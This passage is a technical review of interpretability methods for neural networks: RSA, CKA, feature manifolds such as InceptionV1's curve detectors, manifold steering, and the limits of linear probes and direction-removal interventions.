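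This shows that straight-line measures can overlook a real difference. It doesn't show that distance along the surface is always the better guide, because the next layer computes weighted sums of activations, which depend on where points lie in the surrounding space. A single unit can separate one half of a flat sheet from the other, but if the sheet is tightly rolled up, no single unit can separate the inner half from the outer half. The method also requires knowing the surface in advance, whereas RSA and CKA require only a sample of activations. The surface isn't known for photographs, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest studying small slices of it, for instance by blending a few example images.

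### From distances to neighbourhoods

Lin and Kriegeskorte's topological RSA deliberately ignores differences among the smallest distances in the table and among the largest. Very small distances may be mostly noise. Differences among very large ones may matter little, because two images that a system already tells apart perfectly do not become easier to distinguish when the distance between them grows. The method sets a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, so that distances up to l become 0, distances of u or more become 1, and a distance d in between becomes (d − l)/(u − l). When the thresholds almost coincide, the result is close to the graph of neighbours from the first section. When l is zero and u is the maximum distance, the result is the ordinary table, rescaled.

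Another version links all pairs of points closer than u and replaces each distance with the length of the shortest path through the links. If a Swiss roll is densely sampled and u is smaller than the gap between its turns, the shortest path has to follow the sheet. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate this version with 40 points along a figure eight. Pulling the strands slightly apart at the crossing hardly changes the ordinary distances, but it removes a shortcut and so lengthens the shortest paths between many pairs of points.

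They tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 colour pictures of faces, objects and places. The scans covered eight areas of the visual system. They took one area's table from one person and tried to identify the area by finding the closest average table from the other 23 people. Before applying the thresholds, they replaced the distances with their ranks. Identification was most accurate with l at 0.40 and u at 0.65, which erased all differences among the smallest 40% of distances and among the largest 35%.

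However, tables that emphasised neighbourhoods and tables that kept most of the distances did not differ significantly in accuracy (P = 0.43). Both were more accurate than tables that recorded only the very closest neighbours (P = 0.005 in each case). The result was similar for artificial networks. Lin and Kriegeskorte trained a nine-layer convolutional network ten times from different random starting weights and tried to identify each layer from its table. Tables that emphasised neighbourhoods did as well as tables that kept most of the distances when there was little noise, but worse at higher noise levels.

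The method matched ordinary RSA while using much less information, which supports the view that the middle range of distances is enough to tell these areas and layers apart. But picking one area out of eight is a coarse task, and the other distances may matter for finer questions. For example, testing whether a layer separates two nearly identical positions may require the small distances that the lower threshold removes.

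Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that ordinary RSA cannot capture the shape of a representational space, and they supplement it with tools from topology. Persistent homology can look for loops and cavities using only a distance table, but the last step of RSA reduces two tables to a single correlation, which mixes these features with everything else.

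### High scores without fine structure

A layer can score high by separating only a few coarse groups. For example, a dot might appear at ten adjacent positions at the left end of a long row and at another ten starting a hundred steps to the right. If a layer records only whether the dot is on the left or the right, its activation distances are 0 within a group and 1 between groups. Their linear correlation with the true distances is 0.998 and their rank correlation is 0.87, although the layer doesn't distinguish any positions within a group. Computing the score separately inside each group reveals this loss, because the layer's distances don't vary there. Similarly, a table that mixes photographs of cats and cars may match well only because cats differ from cars.

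Two systems can also match because both inherit the same structure from their inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of image classifiers on 20 small photographs. Two networks with weights scrambled by random noise had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar photographs had only 0.95. To correct for this, Cui and colleagues computed a table of similarities between the raw images, fitted it to each network's own table of similarities, and subtracted the fitted part. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

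They then checked whether the scores of 50 pairs of separately trained networks stood out from those of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected version of CKA distinguished all of the trained pairs from random networks. Ordinary CKA distinguished either none or 28% of them, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version distinguished more than a few.

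If the question is whether a layer preserves the similarity structure of its own input, subtracting pixel similarity would remove what we want to measure. The random networks suggest that a layer can inherit much of the similarity between images without any training, so a high score against pixels is not evidence that the model learned to preserve it. An untrained network of the same design gives the baseline for that comparison. Subtracting pixel similarity makes sense when the comparison is with something else, such as the angle of an object, because pictures of an object at similar angles usually have similar pixels too.

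CKA can also be high for unrelated layers when there are few inputs and many units. Long lists of random numbers all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so two tables of such distances look alike. If two layers of 768 units contained only independent random numbers, their CKA would be about 0.88 for 100 images and about 0.07 for 10,000. Researchers have developed an unbiased version, which the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists among the variants of CKA.

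The number of pairs can likewise make a result look more precise than it is. Lin and Kriegeskorte's 62 pictures yield 1,891 distances, but each picture contributes to 61 of them, so one odd picture can shift the correlation. They estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling both the people and the pictures 1,000 times and repeating the analysis each time. They also warn that shortest-path distances are especially sensitive to the choice of pictures, since removing one picture can break a path between two others.

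Newer measures have not settled which comparison to use. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, report that surveys, benchmarks and systematic evaluations consistently find that no single measure captures all aspects of similarity. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's comparison fits that finding. They varied the initial weights, number of classes and random seed of their small networks, and the scores from metric similarity analysis fell evenly as more of these differed. RSA showed only slight differences between networks that started with small weights and those that started with large ones. But this comparison tested whether a measure can sort networks by how they were trained, and a measure that does this well may not be the best for detecting whether neighbouring positions stay close.

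A perfect score also doesn't automatically extend to new images. *Contravariance Theory* points out that a CKA score from a finite sample applies only to the inputs in that sample, unless those inputs determine how the networks behave on the rest. A match on 62 pictures of faces, objects and places would not show how a layer arranges a thousand pictures of one face as it moves across the frame.

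## Continuous properties as curves and surfaces in activation space

Researchers can study how a layer represents a property of an image, such as a face's horizontal position, by changing that property in small steps and recording the layer's activation vector at each step. If the property varies continuously, the vector traces a curve. If a second property also varies, such as the face's vertical position, the vector usually traces a surface. This curve or surface is called a feature manifold. If x(θ) is the image in which the varied property has the value θ, and f maps images to activations, the feature manifold is the set of all points f(x(θ)).

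### Equivariance

Some properties change through a transformation of the whole image, such as a shift or a rotation. Write g for the transformation and g·x for the transformed image. A layer is equivariant if

f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x)

where ρ(g) is a transformation of activation space that depends on g but not on the image. In words, transforming the image and then computing its activations gives the same result as computing the activations and then transforming them. Convolutional layers behave this way for shifts: moving the image one pixel to the right moves the feature map one cell to the right, apart from effects at the border. If ρ(g) changes nothing, the layer is invariant to g, and its activations carry no trace of the transformation.

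The equation means little unless ρ(g) is simple. Any layer that gives every image different activations satisfies it, because ρ(g) could consist of recovering the image, transforming it and computing the activations again. Researchers therefore usually require ρ(g) to be a matrix. If these matrices only rotate or reflect activation space, they leave distances alone:

‖f(g·x) − f(g·y)‖ = ‖ρ(g)(f(x) − f(y))‖ = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

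For rotated copies of one image, the distance between two activations then depends only on the angle between the copies, but it doesn't necessarily increase with that angle.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most closely studied feature manifold in a vision network represents the orientation of curved lines in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. An arc that bulges upwards bulges downwards after half a turn, so its orientation covers the full 360°, whereas a straight line looks the same after 180°.

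In 2020, researchers reverse-engineering the network described ten units in one early layer that each respond most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. As the curve turns away from that orientation, the unit's response fades and another unit's grows. Colour and brightness have little effect on the responses. If the ten units were identical except for preferred orientations spaced 36° apart, turning the curve by 36° would shift each unit's activation to the next unit, and ρ(g) would be a reordering of the units. But the real units leave gaps at some orientations that none of them prefers.

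The missing orientations turned up in combinations of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in x. Training penalises using many directions at once, so each activation vector uses only a few. Gorton trained autoencoders on activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. The layer with the curve detectors has several parallel branches, and Gorton used only the branch that contains most of the detectors. The autoencoder for that branch had eight times as many directions as the branch has units. Some of the resulting features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in the gaps between them.

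One unit had puzzled earlier researchers because it responded to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton raised the training penalty on using features, the feature for both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger. Gorton presents these results as a very early report based on examples. They show that the layer carries information about the missing orientations, but the number of curve features is weak evidence about the network, since it also depends on the size of the penalty and how many directions the autoencoder has.

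*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single directions with blocks of directions. Its block-sparse featurizers allow only a few blocks to contribute to each activation vector, but the directions within an active block can combine in any proportion. The size of a block's contribution indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the contribution's position within the block indicates the feature's value. In InceptionV1, one block with 16 dimensions stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the curve turned. On this account, each curve detector and each of Gorton's curve features covers a short stretch of one continuous loop.

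Fel and colleagues decomposed the loop into harmonics. As the curve makes a full turn, the first harmonic goes round a circle once, the second twice, and the third three times. These three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. As a control, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of the same strength. The second and third harmonics then accounted for about 0.04% each, so noise cannot explain the original figures. Both had even larger shares in the network's responses before any decomposition, at 26% and 17%.

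The control does not rule out that the higher harmonics simply follow from the curve detectors' fairly narrow orientation tuning. A unit that reads only the first harmonic responds in one broad wave over the whole circle, and any narrower response requires higher harmonics. Measuring them shows how much each one contributes, and those contributions determine the distances between orientations.

### How harmonics change distances

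Suppose a layer encodes an angle θ as

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

The first two numbers determine θ, so no two angles share a code and the circle of orientations keeps its topology. The code is also equivariant. Turning the curve by an angle α rotates the first pair of numbers by α and the second pair by 2α. For two curves that differ by an angle δ, the squared distance between their codes is

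4 sin²(δ/2) + 4 sin²(δ)

At 180° the squared distance is 4 + 0, so the distance is 2. At 90° it is 2 + 4, so the distance is √6, or about 2.45. Opposite orientations therefore lie closer together than orientations at right angles, so the curve preserves the topology but not the order of the distances.

The second harmonic alone, (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), gives θ and θ + 180° the same code, like the arrows with doubled angles in the section on topology. Fel and colleagues think that some families of curve-detecting units read from this harmonic, and that this explains why those units respond in the same way to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180°.

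| Difference in orientation | First harmonic only | Second harmonic only | Both, equally strong | First three, with InceptionV1's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.76 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 1.47 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 1.52 |
| 150° | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 1.62 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.68 |

The last column uses the measured shares of variance and assumes that each harmonic traces a perfect circle. The distances stay in the right order, but going from 90° to 180° increases the distance by only 15%, compared with 41% for the first harmonic alone. With just the first two harmonics, the distances stay in order only if the first has at least four times the variance of the second. In InceptionV1 it has about 3.2 times as much, but adding the third harmonic is enough to keep the distances in order.

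### When distance along the curve matches the property

A circle needs only two dimensions, but the extra harmonics bend the curve through more, which lets the next layer compute more functions of the same property. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that each layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs. A weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ can only rise and fall once per turn. Adding cos 2θ and sin 2θ allows sums that peak twice per turn or have one sharper peak.

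Modell and colleagues also ask when the bent curve still reflects the property's own distances. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the days of the year with the number of days separating them. They first hypothesize that a continuous one-to-one map takes each value to a direction in activation space, represented by a unit vector. If the set of values is compact, this map is a homeomorphism onto its image, for the same reason as in one-to-one ReLU networks.

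Their second hypothesis concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For values that are close together, it states that the cosine similarity of their vectors equals h(d²), where h is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Identical values have a similarity of 1, so for a small d the similarity is about 1 + h′(0)d², and the distance between the vectors is about √(−2h′(0)) times d. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem:

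length of a path in activation space = √(−2h′(0)) × length of the same path among the feature's values

Shortest paths between values of the property therefore correspond to shortest paths along the curve or surface in activation space, with all lengths scaled by the same factor. The two-harmonic code satisfies both hypotheses once we divide it by √2 to give it length 1. Distance along its curve is √2.5, or about 1.58, times the angle in radians, although straight-line distances put the orientations in the wrong order.

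Modell and colleagues tested these ideas on text only. They took vectors for the names of colours and the dates of the year from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and activations for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They estimated distances along each manifold as shortest paths through a graph of nearest neighbours. For dates, these distances correlated at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker. The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, but more recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the correlation reached 0.99.

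The result for years is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed. Any smooth curve that doesn't cross itself matches a straight line perfectly if researchers can choose the spacing of the values, so the theorem can be tested only when the distance between values is set independently, for example by the calendar. In their tests on text embeddings, they also had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions before the distances matched, and they found clear structure in the dimensions they left out. These experiments don't show whether vision models satisfy the second hypothesis.

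### Moving along the curve

If a model's activations for some property lie on a curve, changing the property by moving along the curve should work better than moving in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using the simulated car in a valley from the first section. Their model receives a frame and an action (push left, push right or do nothing) and predicts the next frame. An encoder compresses each frame to 64 numbers. They sorted these activations by the car's position, averaged them within 100 narrow ranges of position, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

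They then moved the activation in 20 steps from a position low on the right-hand slope to one near the goal. Only the path along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place in the decoded pictures, then jumped to its destination. A linear probe could still recover the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. So a property can be easy to read with a linear formula even when a straight path between two of its values passes through activations that the decoder can't turn into a coherent picture.

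Wurgaft and colleagues also computed an isometry score, which is the correlation between distances along the curve of activations and distances along the curve of the model's outputs. The score compares activations with outputs, so a high score does not show that activations preserve distances among the inputs. For the car, the score was 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances between activations. The straight-line figure is low because the curve folds back far enough that the encoder gives similar activations to a car at the left wall and a car near the goal on the right.

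The high figure is less informative because the "output" was a set of probabilities, one for each position, rather than the predicted picture. Wurgaft and colleagues derived each probability from the distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position. The score therefore compares distances between activations with values calculated from such distances. The decoded pictures provide more independent evidence.

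Experiments on the language model Llama 3.1 8B avoid this circularity because the outputs are the model's own probabilities for possible answers. The prompts were sums, such as finding the day four days after Monday.

| Property | Score along the curve | Score for straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

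When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the curve from one day to another, the model's answers passed through the days in between, which straight paths often skipped. By their measure, outputs along the curves were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along straight paths. Some of this advantage may come from disturbing less of the activation, because moving along the curve changed only 64 directions of the activation vector and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight path replaced the whole vector.

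Even without that difference, these results could be explained in two ways. The model may compute with the shape of the curve, or its later layers may fail on activations unlike those produced in training, which a straight path is more likely to create. The method also needs examples labelled with the property's values, or at least their order, and so far it has worked on properties whose order is common knowledge.

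### Single directions or regions

Much interpretability research assumes that each concept has its own direction in activation space, and that the amount of activation in that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This is the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis. It is practical because directions are simple to compute with and sparse autoencoders can find thousands of them without labels. Goodfire, which argues for curved geometry, calls the approach surprisingly powerful.

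Part of the disagreement is over the word "linear". Modell and colleagues describe a broader version of the hypothesis, in which an activation vector is still a sum of contributions from separate features, but each contribution can point anywhere within a small subspace. The curve block in InceptionV1 fits this version but not the narrower one, which limits each feature to a single direction. The dispute is therefore more about that limit than about whether features add up.

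Sparse autoencoders cannot settle this by themselves, because a set of separate directions can also describe a curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) distinguishes several ways this happens. At one extreme, a few directions act as shared coordinates, as two do for a circle. At the other, each direction covers its own small stretch of the curve. On synthetic data, Goodfire's researchers found both patterns, depending on how many directions the autoencoder could use at once. In real models they found a mixture, with directions covering overlapping stretches of different sizes. Gorton's separate curve features are therefore compatible with a continuous loop.

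An opposing idea is that a concept is a region. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, give the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, and still be a tree. In the full study, Fel and colleagues applied block-sparse featurizers to the patch tokens in the last layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. They allowed each block up to 16 dimensions and found that blocks used between two and four on average. They suggest that this may come from the spatial nature of visual tasks.

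The figure of two to four dimensions depends on the measure. Fel and colleagues used stable rank, which compares the total variation in a block with the variation along its strongest direction, so weak directions count for little. Measured by effective rank in the same study, two of the three kinds of featurizer used about 60% or more of the 16 dimensions, or roughly ten. The number of dimensions can also differ from the number of properties that vary. For example, a circle has a stable rank of 2, although a single angle determines every point on it.

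A more basic objection is that a method built to find subspaces will find them. Fel and colleagues partly accept this, describing any such method as a hypothesis about how activations arise. In their synthetic test, block-sparse featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the hidden shapes, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. But the test data were sums of low-dimensional shapes, which is the structure the method assumes.

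Better evidence against the view that grouping adds nothing comes from comparing how many bits each method needs to describe DINOv3's activations to a given accuracy. Blocks of directions needed fewer bits than single directions, usually with two to four dimensions per block for the featurizer studied most closely. This doesn't establish that each block represents one continuous concept, because much of the saving comes from naming a whole block at once instead of listing its directions. Separate features that often occur together, such as an animal's ears and whiskers, could produce the same saving.

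Testing with a known property avoids some of these problems. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around them. They searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that changed with the lighting, and found one that tracked the amount of sunlight and another that tracked the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. The featurizer was trained without any information about the sun, so the method did not create the match with the lighting. But the amount of sunlight showed up mainly in the overall size of the block's contribution, a single number that a single direction could in principle also represent.

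## Structure that can be read out and structure that is used

One block of DINOv3's activations tracks the amount of sunlight, but that doesn't show that the model uses this information. Linear probes test what information a layer contains and interventions test whether the model uses it, but both methods can give misleading results.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a way to monitor the layers of an image classifier. A typical experiment has four steps:

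1. Freeze the trained model, so that nothing in the experiment changes its weights.
2. Run it on a set of images and record one layer's activation vector h for each image or patch, together with the known value y of some property.
3. Fit a weight vector w and a constant b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to y, for instance by minimising the average squared error. For categories, fit one weight vector per category and turn the results into probabilities.
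4. Score the predictions on images that played no part in the fitting.

The last step matters because a probe on 768 units has 769 adjustable numbers, so it can usually fit any values on 769 activation vectors. Patches from one photograph also resemble each other, so they should all go in the same set, either training or test.

A probe's score measures how easily a weighted sum can extract the information in a layer, not how much information is there. Each layer computes its activations from earlier ones, so it can't add information about the image, but it can rearrange that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. This is why Alain and Bengio's probes did better in deeper layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. Their error on ImageNet photographs fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks with 1,024 feature maps each.

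A high score therefore shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property for new images of the same kind. A low score may mean that the information is gone, or that a weighted sum can't extract it. For example, if a unit's value x is positive as often as negative, a linear probe on that unit can't recover |x|, although x determines it exactly.

### Newman's objection

A good probe score establishes a match between activations and a property. The mathematician Max Newman showed how little a match can amount to. His target was Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world and nothing of its qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, argued roughly as follows:

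1. Two systems have the same structure if their members can pair off one to one, so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are.
2. Any set of pairs counts as a relation.
3. Take a system with a known structure and any other collection with equally many members. Pair the members off in any way, and let a new relation hold between two things in the collection exactly when their partners are related.
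4. Under this new relation, the collection has the same structure as the original system.
5. To say that some relation gives a collection a certain structure is therefore to say only that it has the right number of members.

The claim that activations map onto the image is nearly empty until someone specifies which relations between activations count. For example, if we assign a different pebble to each of the 196 patches of a photograph and call two pebbles neighbours when their patches touch, the pebbles mirror the image layout perfectly. With neighbours defined the same way, any 196 distinct activation vectors would also mirror it perfectly, whatever network they came from and whether or not it was trained.

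Newman considered two restrictions on Russell's behalf. The first excludes relations that are only lists of pairs. Newman replied that once the things have names, we can describe the same pairs in another way, for instance as things whose names come from different alphabets. The second allows only important relations, but we can't compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they link. Newman concluded that Russell would have to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as nearness in space and time.

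The objection is easier to answer for neural networks, because researchers can inspect the activations and choose the relation in advance. When they compare distance tables, they fix a measure of distance, and when they use linear probes, they allow only weighted sums of activations. Some philosophers of cognitive science give a more demanding reply, that only relations the system uses should count. The standard example is the rat's place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and rats seem to use the resulting sequences to plan short routes. Later processing in the rat's brain responds to this co-activation, and the match between co-activation and real distances helps explain how the rat reaches food. The pebbles fail this test because nothing responds to the "neighbour" relation among them.

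### Controls that restrict the match

Testing on new images rules out the crudest matches, because an arbitrary list of pairings can't be used to predict anything about an image it doesn't cover. But a flexible probe can still find matches that reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations keep all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

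Hewitt and Liang tested how well probes could identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they invented a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
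|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the task with random labels. Limiting a probe's capacity is therefore a practical way to limit which relations count as structure, and testing the probe on random labels shows whether the limit is tight enough to exclude arbitrary relations.

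Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because each word's random tag never changes, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The fixed tags reward pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity.

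Untrained networks provide a baseline for probes, as they do for comparisons of distance tables. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained convolutional network on handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Without this baseline, the same improvement in a trained network would look like a result of training.

A probe may also predict a property from something that is only correlated with it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in probes that predict success or failure from a language model's activations. Success rates varied with position, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. All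 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls.

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) isolate a property by changing a single concept in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath". They train probes on the original captions of some images and test them on edited captions of other images. They also run the same test on word counts, to see what a probe can detect from the words alone, without the model's processing.

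New combinations of coordinates are a stricter test of a probe than new images. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes probes for the coordinates of objects in charts. The training images covered every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but left out 16 combinations of the two for testing. A probe that had memorised each place separately would fail on those combinations.

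### Depth in an image classifier

An image classifier learns only from labels, so any information about distance in its activations is a by-product. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a base-size vision transformer for this information, using indoor photographs with measured depths. A linear probe predicted each patch's average distance from the camera, divided by 10 metres. Sanghavi probed the patch embedding (layer 0) and the output of each of the 12 transformer layers, training on 675 photographs and testing on 654 others.

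The lowest average error was 0.0875, or about 88 centimetres, at layer 8. The best layer in an untrained copy of the network had an error of about 0.107. Sanghavi reports a 23% improvement, but these figures give 18%, and comparing layer 8 in both networks gives 22% (the untrained error there was 0.1122).

Sanghavi attributes the untrained network's performance to its positional encodings, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something closer than the top. Training might therefore lower the error partly by making position easier to read, without adding anything about the room in the photograph. Shuffling the depths among photographs at each patch position would show how well a probe can do from position alone. The study's claim that depth is easiest to read at a later layer than object boundaries is also weakly supported. Boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5, but the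 depth error was 0.0875 at both layer 5 and layer 8.

Sanghavi then removed the direction that the probe reads. With ŵ for the weight vector scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

| Layer | Original error | Probe's direction removed | Increase | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1127 | 0.2850 | 153% | 0.1228 |
| 5 | 0.0875 | 0.2291 | 162% | 0.0874 |
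| 6 | 0.0878 | 0.1305 | 49% | 0.0892 |
| 8 | 0.0875 | 0.1601 | 83% | 0.0874 |
| 12 | 0.0992 | 0.2331 | 135% | 0.0992 |

Removing one direction raised the probe's error by up to 165%, depending on the layer, and Sanghavi reports that removing any other direction changed it by less than 1%. These errors all come from applying the original probe to altered activations, so they don't establish that the network keeps depth in only one direction out of 768. The table also doesn't include any measurement of the classifier's output.

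The formula also guarantees that the probe fails. Because ŵ points the same way as w, (h·ŵ)(w·ŵ) equals w·h, so

w·h′ + b = w·h − w·h + b = b

The probe now gives the same depth, b, for every patch of every photograph. This would happen to any linear probe, even one trained on random labels. The new error measures only how far b is from the true depths, which are the same at every layer. Sanghavi suggests that the small increase at layer 6 may mean depth is spread over several directions there. A simpler explanation is that b happened to be a better guess at that layer.

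Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually and took the smooth rise in error as evidence against circularity. But removing a fraction α of the direction changes the prediction to (1 − α)w·h + b, which moves smoothly towards b as α increases, regardless of what the network does.

The random directions are a weak comparison. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so removing one hardly affects what the probe reads. Sanghavi tried only ten random directions, and the errors in the table still rose by 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6.

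In another test, Sanghavi swapped the component along the probe's direction between photographs with very different depths, then ran the later layers. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its original effect on the next layer's probe and 18% on layer 12's. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. However, each layer has its own probe, and a later probe pointing in a different direction would detect less of the swapped component even if that component passed through unchanged.

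Sanghavi acknowledges that removing the direction shows that the probe relies on it, but not that the model uses depth to classify. Testing whether it does would require measuring how the removal changes the classifier's output.

### Removing information from a running model

Even an effect on the output can be hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a layer that stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), while the probe reads only the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the altered activations can read y from the remaining copy. If later layers read the first copy, the model fails although the fact is still there. If they read the other copy, the model succeeds, which wrongly suggests that it doesn't need the fact.

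Jiang found both patterns in small models that process sequences of symbols. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by almost a third, yet a newly trained probe still scored perfectly. In models that tracked whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, removing one direction had little effect.

To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. On the odd-or-even task and another that tracked permutations, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger sets reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The models did depend on the directions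 that carried the information, but removing a single direction had not revealed this.

Many runs reached the limit of 100 removed directions while probes could still decode some information. Linear removal can also leave information in a nonlinear form. In one run, new probes fell to chance after 23 removals, but the model still solved the task.

Vision transformers can also hold readable information that no longer affects their answers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained one to count black shapes and swapped individual tokens between images. In the final layers, probes could read the count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that token did not change the model's answer. The count was harder to read in the middle layers, but moving a shape's token from an image with two shapes to the matching place in an image with one shape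 changed the answer from one to two.

The model answers from its classification token, so a shape's token can affect the answer only while later attention steps can still read from it. Likewise, if Sanghavi's model classifies from its classification token, the depth information in its last layer's patch tokens can't affect the label. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images in a single model, so the pattern may differ elsewhere. But *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, which handles images and text. A probe scored perfectly at all 32 layers, but layer 5 was by far the most important site for interventions.

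Newman's objection applies to interventions too. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers can transform its activations, swap some of the resulting values between inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if any invertible transformation is allowed. In its experiments, flexible transformations produced perfect matches even in language models with random weights. Allowing only linear transformations avoids this result, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

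### Activations that no image produces

An intervention can also create activations that never occur when the model processes real inputs. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of natural activations that fill a disk of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk, at a distance of r√2 from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces such points for almost any shape, except boxes aligned with the axes. They also tested three common kinds of intervention, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

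Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. If W is the next weight matrix and v is a change to the activation h for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the next layer computes the same result. But an unnatural activation can also switch on a pathway that real inputs never use. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

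Removing a depth direction from a running classifier would carry this risk, because the formula sets the component along that direction to zero. If the component ranged from 3 to 5 in real photographs, the classifier might fail even if it doesn't use depth, because zero is outside the normal range. Replacing the component with its average, 4, would remove the differences between patches and keep the value within that range. But the new value could still be unnatural in combination with the rest of a patch's activation, since a patch showing the far end of a corridor would now have the depth of a nearby wall.

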